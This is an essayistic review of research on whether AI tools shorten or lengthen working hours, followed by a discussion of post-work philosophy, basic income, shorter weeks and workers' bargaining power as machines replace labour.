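Estimates of the time AI saves do not show whether people work less. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this by linking a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to government records of their pay and hours. The survey, from late 2024, covered 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until December 2024. Hours and earnings changed no differently for users than for non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. The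 result held even for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains.

Two per cent of a 40-hour week is 48 minutes. Humlum and Vestergaard reported an average time saving of 3 per cent, or 72 minutes, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the study. If users had gone home when they finished, their shorter hours would probably have appeared in the records. Their pay did not rise either, so they had no extra income that might have led them to want a shorter week.

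When Humlum and Vestergaard asked users what they did with the saved time, 85 per cent said they moved on to other tasks and about 30 per cent said they spent longer on the same ones. Fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. (People could evidently give more than one answer.)

Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12 per cent of users said chatbots had added to their workload. About 8 per cent had taken on entirely new tasks, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers promoted chatbots. About 35 per cent of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or making sure people used AI ethically and within the rules. Pupils who save time by generating homework with AI make more work for teachers, who reported looking for it. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot said chatbots had given them more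 to do.

Employers' records probably miss a report finished at nine in the evening or an afternoon hour spent on a phone. Recorded hours may therefore have stayed the same while the hours people actually work changed.

### Longer days

Time diaries can capture work that employers never record. In the American Time Use Survey, people account for everything they did the day before in 15-minute blocks. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the diaries of about 124,000 people from 2004 to 2023. They excluded the technology industry because they wanted to study people who use AI rather than those who invent it. To measure the effect of ChatGPT, they ranked occupations by how far AI can do or assist their tasks, a score called AI exposure, and compared 2022 with 2023. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of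 work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. The average person in the sample worked 35.2 hours a week.

Over the whole period, with a broader measure based on AI patents, the same increase in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work. Some of that reflects lasting differences between occupations, since managers work longer than dancers with or without AI. When Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself over time, the figure fell to about 1.15 hours. People mostly gave up leisure away from screens, such as relaxing, socialising and travelling.

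One of their three explanations is higher productivity. If AI makes an hour of work more valuable, the substitution effect leads people to work more hours. In line with this, the link with long hours was stronger when they measured how much AI assists people minus how much it replaces them. Hourly pay was also higher in occupations that AI mainly assists.

Closer monitoring could lengthen the day too. In the model that Jiang and colleagues adapt, an employer pays a fixed sum plus a share of the worker's output. Output depends partly on luck, and workers dislike risky pay, so the harder it is to tell effort from luck, the smaller the share the employer offers. In the simplest version of the model,

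share = 1 ÷ (1 + risk)

where risk combines the amount of luck in output, the worker's dislike of uncertainty and how quickly extra effort becomes tiring. If risk is 1, the share is a half. If tracking software removes half the risk, the share rises to two-thirds and the worker puts in a third more effort. As evidence, Jiang and colleagues use the sudden move to remote work in 2020. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more in those with greater exposure to AI monitoring.

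The last explanation is weak bargaining power. Workers who became richer because of AI would want to take some of the gain as free time, but those with few other employers to choose from can't insist on a share. Firms in very competitive markets may have little to share because they pass the gains on to customers. Jiang and colleagues found that the extra hours were greatest in these two situations.

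The ChatGPT estimate is implausibly large. Only 28.2 per cent of American workers used AI in a given week in late 2024, about a year after the diaries end. Even if half the workers in the more exposed jobs had used it in 2023 and nobody in the less exposed ones had, each user would have had to work seven and a half more hours a week to produce the estimate. Other changes between 2022 and 2023, such as new rules on remote working, may have affected office workers' hours, and a comparison of two years can't easily separate their effects from ChatGPT's. The 1.15-hour estimate is more plausible, but it mostly concerns older kinds of AI.

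Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI could lengthen the working day without anyone ordering it. They studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months. Ye watched people work on site and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university's business school, that employees took on work that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have done. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the natural pauses in the day disappeared. Many kept several tasks going at once, and some ran multiple AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. People described a feeling of momentum as they worked, but some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole.

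Ye thinks the process can reinforce itself because managers come to expect the faster pace. The interview includes no figures for hours, and people at a technology company with broad access to AI tools are not typical workers. But the company belongs to the industry that Jiang and colleagues left out, so the two studies suggest the same pattern in different groups of people.

Other employers do tell workers to produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI tools, using data up to April 2026. After adopting the tools, developers proposed more code changes of every type, including new features, bug fixes and maintenance. The researchers could not check what the changes achieved. As the title implies, colleagues also have to review the extra code, which takes up some of the time saved in writing it.

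The most recent figures come from an October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans in computer-based jobs. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 46 per cent of AI users said their employers expected them to handle more since they began using AI, and 26 per cent put the saved time into extra work. The poll deserves less weight than the academic studies because Hubstaff, which sells software for tracking employees' time, paid for it.

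### Resting at work

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked people for their total time at work and, separately, for the time they spent working, excluding breaks and idle spells. People who had used AI in the past week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, or 1.4 per cent across all workers. About half of the users reported saving almost no time, while a few reported saving more than 20 per cent.

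Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output on a scale where their output before AI was 100. The change in output had almost no correlation with the time saved (0.008). They conclude that workers take the saved time mainly as on-the-job leisure, meaning working hours spent on something other than work. In their view, many salaried workers have a fixed amount of work and no reason to do more once they finish it. Users who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, whether or not their output had changed.

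Their figures only partly support this conclusion. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour of a 40-hour week. If users work for 36 of those hours, a 3.8 per cent cut frees almost an hour and a half. Either users spent most of the saved time on something other than leisure, or the 1.3-point rise is for all workers, not just users, which would fit the 1.4 per cent average. More than a third of users said their output had fallen since they began using AI. Suh and Oh attribute this to inexperience, but some users may have misunderstood the question.

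Danish users rarely said they took more breaks, and their answers may differ from the Korean findings partly because of how the researchers asked. Suh and Oh could infer leisure from separate questions about time, while the Danes had to say outright that they rested during working hours, in a survey sent through the national statistics office. If the Korean result is right, AI is reducing necessary labour but not the hours people spend at work, so a larger part of the working week produces nothing.

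AI may also save time on unpaid work, where no employer decides how people use the time saved. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* describes a study by Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, who examined the browsing histories of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that took up ChatGPT spent more time online and used the extra time for things like games, social media and streaming. Their time on practical websites stayed the same. Blank, Schubert and Zhang would have expected people who spend more time online to do more practical tasks there too, so they infer from the unchanged time that people now get 76 to 176 per cent more done per hour on such tasks. That range comes from a model, not direct measurement, and the data exclude phones. The study also does not cover cooking, cleaning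 or looking after children, which take up far more of the unpaid week than browsing does.

### Less email

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the email, document and meeting software they already used. The researchers used the software's logs, rather than workers' memories, to measure how everyone spent their time. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

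Before the experiment, people averaged 11.7 hours a week on email. Those given Copilot then spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on it than those who weren't. Many of them seldom used Copilot, but Dillon and colleagues estimate that regular users, who used it in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours. They divide the average saving by the share of people who became regular users because of the experiment, about 36 per cent (1.29 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6). This assumes that occasional users saved nothing, so if they did save some time, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

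People who got Copilot replied to about as many email threads as before, so they were doing roughly the same work in less time. Their email in the evenings and at weekends, which had averaged 2.2 hours a week, fell by 18 minutes overall and by about 50 minutes among regular users. This is the best evidence so far that AI has given workers some free time, though the logs don't record whether they used those evenings for other work. The logs also don't record how they used the hours saved during the day, which may have gone into other tasks, as in Denmark, or into longer breaks.

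Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues think this is because workers can change how they handle their own email but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Firms that redesign work for everyone could presumably save more time, as firms in the four-day-week trials did by cutting meetings. Two years later the pattern seems much the same. Using a Gallup survey, Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate.

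### Why the results differ

*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), by the Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo, found a different pattern from Jiang and colleagues in the same country, using the American government's monthly household survey. Before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, people in occupations more exposed to AI had longer hours and faster pay growth. Afterwards both links weakened markedly. People in exposed jobs that had also adopted AI became less likely to find new work, and exposed workers more often changed duties within the jobs they had. Ahn and Carollo think employers' demand for exposed workers softened. If so, any fall in these workers' hours came from lower demand rather than from workers choosing more free time.

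| Study | Place and end of data | Measure of AI | Measure of time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | United States, 2023 | Exposure of the occupation | Diary of the previous day | 3.75 more hours a week in more exposed jobs |
| Dillon and colleagues | 66 large firms, October 2024 | Random access to Copilot | Software logs | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, December 2024 | Worker's own use | Government records | No effect above 2% |
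| Suh and Oh | South Korea, June 2025 | Worker's own use | Worker's recall | 3.8% less working time among users |
| Ahn and Carollo | United States, mid-2026 | Exposure, and AI skills in job adverts | Household survey | Link between exposure and long hours weakened |

An exposure score applies to everyone in an occupation, including people who never use AI, so it also reflects other changes in those jobs. Comparing users with non-users avoids this problem, but people choose whether to use AI, and those with the most work may be the quickest to try it. Random assignment addresses both problems, but Dillon and colleagues could randomly assign only one early tool and could not observe total hours.

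How researchers measure time also affects the results. In the time-use data, 37.5 per cent of people report a usual week of exactly 40 hours, and many of them must be rounding. Half an hour of extra work in the evening would not change that answer. A diary would record it, but each diary covers only one day of one person's life, so small changes are easy to miss even with thousands of diaries.

A single firm can also differ from the national average. If one user in ten worked four hours more because of AI and another one in ten worked four hours less, average hours would not change. People at the company Ye studied could therefore be working much harder even if the Danish result also held in America.

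AI has improved since most of these data were collected. The diaries end in 2023, the email logs and Danish records in 2024, and the Korean survey in mid-2025. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The American and European surveys run into 2026, but they measure time saved rather than hours worked, and Ahn and Carollo cannot tell which individuals use AI.

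AI agents could save workers much more time. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a task that would take her eight hours, and she spends half an hour writing the instructions and two hours checking the result. She has saved five and a half hours, more than twice what the average American user saves in a week. That is too much time to spend on longer breaks, so she or her employer has to decide whether she starts another task or goes home. Some of the people Ye observed ran several agents at once and filled the time with more work.

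## Whether a society with less work would be better

Whether people would live better with less work is partly a moral question. Post-work writers think they would. They claim that paid work is bad for many of the people who do it, that society could cut it sharply, and that income should not depend on it. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A person who finds most jobs miserable may want better jobs rather than fewer. Dean Baker thinks Americans could work much shorter years, but he still expects them to live on wages. A supporter of basic income may want it only to relieve poverty, and expect almost everyone to keep a full-time job.

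### The post-work case

Kathi Weeks, an American political theorist, attacks the work ethic, the belief that hard work at a job is a moral duty and the centre of a good life. In *The Problem with Work* (2011), she argues that even movements for equal pay have mostly treated having a job as natural and inevitable. Her article *The Problems with Work* (2014) includes in overwork both paid hours and the time people spend preparing for work, looking for it, worrying about it and recovering from it. She adds that the paid economy depends on unpaid housework and care. She thinks the work ethic matters more to employers now than in the industrial age, because service jobs often require a "good attitude" and managers can't watch every conversation with a customer.

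Weeks supports campaigns for better jobs but expects employers to turn them to their own advantage, for example by answering a demand for more varied work with multitasking. She therefore also wants less work, and "lesser work", meaning that jobs should rank lower among the things people value. Her two practical demands are a thirty-hour week without a pay cut and a guaranteed basic income.

For *The Refusal of Work* (2015), the British sociologist David Frayne interviewed people who had cut their hours or given up their jobs, and many felt judged for it. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams propose a political programme of automating as much work as possible, shortening the working week, paying everyone a basic income and weakening the work ethic. According to *Post-Work Socialism* (2022), a critical essay in the journal Catalyst, they say a basic income would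 let people turn down any job, "making work truly voluntary".

People with a basic income would still have housework to do, however. In *After Work* (2023), Helen Hester and Srnicek argue that household machines have saved so little time partly because standards of cleanliness and child care rose as the machines spread. The American figures fit this, since women's total work barely fell between 1930 and 1970. Hester and Srnicek want people to share more cooking and care outside the family home, in public places good enough that people would choose to use them.

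The Irish legal scholar John Danaher goes further and welcomes the loss of work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) defines work as activity that people do for an economic reward. Danaher accepts that many people really do enjoy their jobs, but he objects to the system those jobs belong to. He argues that it makes sense for each person to take a job, but when everyone does so, most end up with less freedom, less security and little time or attention for anything except staying employable. In his view, surveillance and constant connection make this worse.

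Danaher admits that automation could also spoil life outside work. Machines that could do every job could probably also make scientific discoveries and relieve suffering better than people can, and many people now find purpose in these activities. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he adds that people might become passive recipients of wellbeing. His solution is a life centred on family, friends and games. Following the philosopher Bernard Suits, he defines a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, such as climbing a hill that has a cable car, but he also requires that the outcome not matter for anything beyond the game. Players can still develop real skills and friendships, and he thinks they could devote themselves to a craft more fully without pressure to earn money from it.

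Danaher's own favourite example of craft is Jiro Ono, a Tokyo sushi chef who has spent more than seventy years refining his technique. Ono makes food that other people want to eat, and a game would lack that usefulness to others. If machines made better sushi and nobody ate his, he might still enjoy the skill, but he would lose much of his reason for practising it.

### Who would do the necessary work

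A basic income is worth only what people can buy with it, so one person can stop working only if enough others keep growing food, driving buses and staffing hospitals. *Post-Work Socialism* criticises the post-work programme on this basis. In its example, a society of a billion people makes enough food, housing and medical care for 800 million. Prices rise until the basic income no longer covers everyone's needs, and some people have to go back to work.

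Suppose 100 adults need 1,500 hours of work done each week. If everyone shares it equally, they work 15 hours each. If 30 people live on a basic income and do no work, the other 70 have to work about 21 hours each. If 60 do no work, the other 40 have to work 37.5 hours each. The basic income changes who does the necessary work, but not how much there is.

The essay also argues that the post-work programme would remove the main reasons people work. Societies get work done through compulsion, through a shared belief that everyone should do their part, or through extra pay. A basic income would end the compulsion of need, and Weeks wants to weaken the belief. The author expects pay alone to be an expensive and unreliable way to fill the necessary jobs, and would prefer everyone to share them under a democratic plan.

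Extra pay is probably a better answer than the essay suggests. If nobody had to collect rubbish in order to eat, cities would have to pay refuse workers well or buy better machines, and many people would think that fair. The evidence on unearned income also suggests most people would keep working. But lottery winners and participants in income trials grew up with the work ethic that the programme aims to weaken. Their behaviour suggests that society could afford a basic income while most people still believe in work, though it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if they no longer did.

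The essay also argues that free people would need more than food and rent. Someone who wants to do chemistry or stage concerts in their spare time needs a laboratory or a hall, which other people have to build and maintain, so necessary labour might not fall as far as post-work writers expect. The essay suggests, too, that a life without work may look possible in rich countries partly because people elsewhere make so much of what those countries consume. For example, people abroad do more than half the work behind British consumption.

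### Whether machines are the reason jobs are scarce

In 1980, the French theorist André Gorz wrote that the abolition of work was "already underway", in a passage quoted by Green European Journal's *Post-work*. Later writers have often treated weak demand for workers as a sign that he was right. In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Benanav rejects the theory that machines are already displacing workers and will soon do nearly all work. If it were true, he argues, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, but its growth has slowed. He argues that demand for labour is weak because total output has grown even more slowly than output per hour, which he attributes mainly to excess capacity in manufacturing worldwide.

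The demand for hours grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus productivity growth. If output grows by 5 per cent a year and productivity by 3 per cent, employers want about 2 per cent more hours each year. If output growth drops to 2 per cent and productivity growth to 1.5 per cent, they want only about 0.5 per cent more, even though machines are replacing labour more slowly.

Benanav's account fits the American record, since output per hour has grown more slowly since 1973 than before. His account weakens the claim that a shortage of jobs shows how little work remains. But he wrote before generative AI, so his argument can't settle what AI will do. By mid-2026, American workers estimated that AI was saving about 2 per cent of their hours. Baker reports that economists who have studied AI sector by sector expect productivity growth no faster than in the 1990s technology boom. AI agents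 that can do a day's work on their own could raise productivity faster than that.

### What jobs give people besides money

Some critics of post-work ideas think that jobs are good for people, or could be. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four benefits apart from pay: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, being part of a community and gaining recognition. A job can provide some of these without the others. A gravedigger who works alone knows that people need her work, but may get no recognition for it. Some bankers before the 2008 crash had all of these benefits except contributing to society. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that a just society would care about how these benefits are shared, as well as how income is.

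Their case depends largely on how much time jobs take. They say people with full-time jobs and children have few chances to become good at anything else, and so mostly have to find these benefits at work. Danaher replied in an article for IEET, an ethics and technology think tank. He agrees that money can't replace the four benefits, but says they come from activity, paid or unpaid. His friends find them in sports and hobbies, and he finds some in writing an unpaid blog. If jobs took fewer hours, people would have more time to look for them elsewhere. So Gheaus and Herzog's argument is a good reason to make jobs better and share good ones more fairly, but it does little to justify a forty-hour week.

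Contributing to society may be the hardest of the four benefits of work to replace. *Good Work*, a paper that criticises Gheaus and Herzog, argues that people mostly want the other benefits only if they also want part of their lives to be about the good of others. Volunteering and raising children do good for others, but hobbies often don't. If machines met nearly every need, there would be less for volunteers to do.

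Recognition depends on other people's attitudes, so a basic income can't provide it. Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel, who thinks many working people are angry because those who manage money get the prestige as well as the rewards, while those who make valuable goods do not.

In *Post-work society as an oxymoron* (2021), the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty argues that the idea of a post-work society makes no sense because human societies are necessarily work societies. He thinks we should reform work instead of wishing it away. In *The Case for Work* (2024), he adds that the way employers organise work now is no argument against work itself. In a Farsight interview, *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, he says that needing each other makes people cooperate with those unlike themselves. Without that need, he expects societies to divide into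 groups that exclude one another.

Deranty and Danaher disagree partly because they define work differently. Deranty counts gardening, music or chess as work if people are passionate about it and it meets a real need, while Danaher uses "work" only for activity that people do for economic reward. Nobody could abolish work in Deranty's sense, and Danaher doesn't want to. They do disagree about the prediction of exclusion, and the evidence on it is mixed. Unemployed people in Europe see friends and family about as much as others do, and when they drop out of clubs and outings, it is mainly for lack of money. But other research finds that they socialise mostly with other jobless people, perhaps to avoid being looked down on. Deranty could cite that as a small example of what he fears.

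### People who already live without a job

These findings on unemployed people come from *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on several groups who live without ordinary jobs or could afford to. It compares the groups to learn how people might fare if AI did much of the work. The four researchers work for Google DeepMind, an AI company, but the views are their own.

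| Group | Did they choose? | What research finds |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | No | Lower life satisfaction and worse health, but day-to-day mood much like that of people with jobs |
| People who chose to retire | Yes | Life satisfaction mostly steady, with some decline in memory and thinking |
| People forced to retire | No | Worse mental and physical health than those who chose to |
| Lottery winners | Yes | 85 to 89 per cent keep working |
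| Mothers at home | Some did | The worst adjusted are those who would rather have a job |
| Gulf citizens in state jobs | Mostly | Happier than private-sector employees |

Unemployment harms people. Researchers often study factory closures because they put healthy and unhealthy workers alike out of work. In a Danish study of closures, the death rate among those who lost their jobs was 79 per cent higher in the first year, and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later, although Denmark has a strong welfare system.

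Psychologists disagree about why unemployment causes distress. Marie Jahoda thought that people lose the hidden benefits of a job, such as a daily routine, status and a shared purpose. David Fryer blamed lack of money, which stops people from planning their lives. In an Australian study of unemployed people, money worries predicted distress best, but loss of status, routine and shared purpose mattered too.

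The best evidence about stigma comes from unemployed people who reach pension age and become retired, while their income and daily routine stay nearly the same. Their life satisfaction rose significantly in a German study, and depression fell by 23 per cent in a wider European one. Stigma is a plausible explanation, because people see a pension as something earned, but it may also help that new pensioners can stop looking for a job. The result supports Weeks, because it suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from the belief that everyone of working age ought to have a job.

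Unemployed people also suffer less distress when their partners or many people around them are out of work too. So if AI eliminated everyone's job at once, unemployment might hurt less than it does now. If it eliminated the jobs of translators and clerks but left most people employed, the work ethic would probably survive and those without jobs would bear the full stigma. A general cut in hours avoids this problem because it doesn't single anyone out.

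Chan and colleagues conclude that having a choice matters more to wellbeing than having a job. Forced and voluntary retirees still differ in wellbeing after researchers allow for income and health, but unhappy people may be more likely to remember their retirement as forced, which would exaggerate the difference. Studies of lottery winners fit the same conclusion. In one American study, winners received an average of $7.2 million and most kept working. In Sweden, many winners used the money to take a few weeks' unpaid leave or shorten their hours.

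The review is less convincing when it calls basic income "highly insufficient" for wellbeing. Chan and colleagues left out the basic income trials, partly because most participants have jobs, so they have no direct evidence for this claim. Their evidence does show that money doesn't replace everything people lose with a job. Some of the other benefits of work may be easy to replace, because older people who volunteer for even an hour or two a week tend to have better health and more sense of purpose. However, this may be partly because healthier people are more likely to volunteer.

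### What AI leaders and economists say

People who run AI companies have predicted both high unemployment and an end to the need to work. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in November 2025 that work would be optional within ten to twenty years, and that people might do it the way they now play sport. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would become rich so quickly that it could consider policies it couldn't before.

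Amodei's and Musk's forecasts could describe the same technology under different rules about who gets the income. If half of entry-level jobs disappeared and nothing else changed, young people would be in the position of the unemployed. They would be closer to the lottery winners only if they had a secure income and could still find work if they wanted it.

Dean Baker thinks forecasts of mass unemployment are silly. He was replying to Bill Gates, who had said that AI would take away jobs. Baker argues that America could shorten the working year and also share the gains from a surge in productivity as it did from 1947 to 1973, when productivity and ordinary wages both rose quickly. He gives much of the credit for that period to unions. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to one in the 1950s and 1960s, and just over 6 per cent do now. He blames the law for the decline, because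 union membership has not fallen nearly as much in Canada, which has a similar economy.

Baker also wants a higher minimum wage. If it had kept rising with productivity after 1968, he writes, it would now be close to $28 an hour, more than the median worker earns. He points out that unemployment was below 4 per cent in 1968. But the minimum wage was then well below the median, so the 1968 unemployment rate is weak evidence of what would happen if more than half the workforce were due a rise.

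Alex Tabarrok is also optimistic. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), he says that work took up about 30 per cent of a person's life in 1870 and takes up about 10 per cent now, and that it would be great if AI cut this to 5 per cent in the next fifty years. The share would have to fall by about 1.4 per cent a year, twice the average rate since 1870. Fortune's writer objects that some employers have used AI to fit eight hours' work into two without giving workers the time back.

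### Four policies compared

Campaigners usually propose a shorter week, a basic income, a job guarantee or better public services, each of which deals with a different part of the problem.

| Policy | What it gives people | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter week on the same pay | More free time, while they keep the status and company of a job | Nothing for people without jobs, including unpaid carers |
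| Basic income | Money for everyone, and more freedom to refuse bad jobs | Status, routine and the question of who does necessary work |
| Job guarantee | An income and a recognised role | Free time, unless the jobs are part-time, and the risk of pointless work |
| Public services | Childcare, transport or health care without needing the money for them | Money for everything else, and recognition for people without jobs |

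Weeks proposes a thirty-hour week. With weekly pay unchanged, this would raise hourly pay by a third for people who now work forty hours, about three times the rise that France's 35-hour law caused. That law would probably have reduced employment without public money. If output per hour also rose by a third, employers' wage cost per unit of output would stay the same. That would take about fifteen years at 2 per cent growth a year, so a gradual cut is much more practical than a sudden one.

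There is some good evidence for job guarantees. Chan and colleagues cite research on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Depression. Taking part added about a year to their lives and 4.6 per cent to their lifetime earnings, although it made no difference to their wages in the short run. A randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern version of the programme, had similar results in the 1990s. Experience in the Gulf states is more mixed. In 2001, most of these states employed over 60 per cent of their working citizens, often on good pay for light work. These jobs were so attractive that many young people stayed unemployed while they waited for one. David Graeber objected that Soviet officials invented useless jobs to achieve full employment, and the same objection would apply to a careless job guarantee.

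Public services can reduce the income people need. Under Britain's Minimum Income Standard, free childcare would cut the income that a lone parent with two young children needs by nearly a quarter. Nursery staff would still have to do the work and taxpayers would pay them, so free childcare would save labour only if nurseries cared for more children per adult than parents do at home.

Most post-work writers want to combine two or more of these policies. A basic income helps carers whom a shorter week would miss, while a shorter week lets more people keep a job than a basic income alone would. But all of the policies except a shorter week cost public money, and much of the tax that funds welfare states comes from wages. Humm (2026), in *Building The New Equilibrium Economy*, asks what will happen to welfare states if wage labour loses its central role. He notes that South Korea already spends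 heavily on encouraging births while using more than 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. In an ageing country, people may have to spend some of the time that machines save caring for the old.

### When employers stop needing people

Aristotle imagined shuttles that could weave by themselves, and concluded that master craftsmen would then need no servants and masters no slaves. Servants who were no longer needed would be free of their masters, but would also lose the power to bargain with them. Many supporters of basic income expect it to give people the power to refuse a bad job, but that power is most useful when the employer needs someone to accept.

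Suppose a warehouse worker's labour is worth $1,000 a week to her employer. With no other income, she might take the job for as little as $300. A basic income might let her hold out for $500, so her wage would be between $500 and $1,000. If a robot can do the job for $700, the employer won't pay her more than that. If the robot's cost falls to $400, no wage suits them both. She has her free time and her basic income, but refusing to work no longer puts pressure on the firm. Her living standard now depends on whoever sets the basic income.

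The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that slow wage growth comes from policies that have given employers too much power over workers, and has little to do with technology. It proposes strengthening workers' bargaining position. This is a sensible response to AI that makes workers more productive, and the long-running gap between American pay and output per hour supports it. It would do much less for a warehouse worker if a robot cost less than any wage she would accept, because a union's main threat is to stop work, and her employer could use the robot instead.

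Chan and colleagues give two examples of the danger of relying on a single provider. When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45 per cent and men's by 21 per cent, largely because many of the women had given up earnings to raise children. Gulf governments cut subsidies after the oil price fell in the 2010s, and often responded to protests with repression. Both cases suggest that a comfortable income is insecure if its recipients can't easily leave or object.

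Pensioners in democracies are a more hopeful example than citizens of the Gulf states, whose governments didn't have to win free elections. Few pensioners could threaten employers by stopping work, yet they have kept a large claim on what others produce. They can vote, most workers expect to become pensioners, and many people think pensioners have earned their money through decades of work. A generation that had never had jobs couldn't claim to have earned its money that way. It would need some other claim, such as legal ownership of a share of the machines, which would be easier to win while employers still need people to work.
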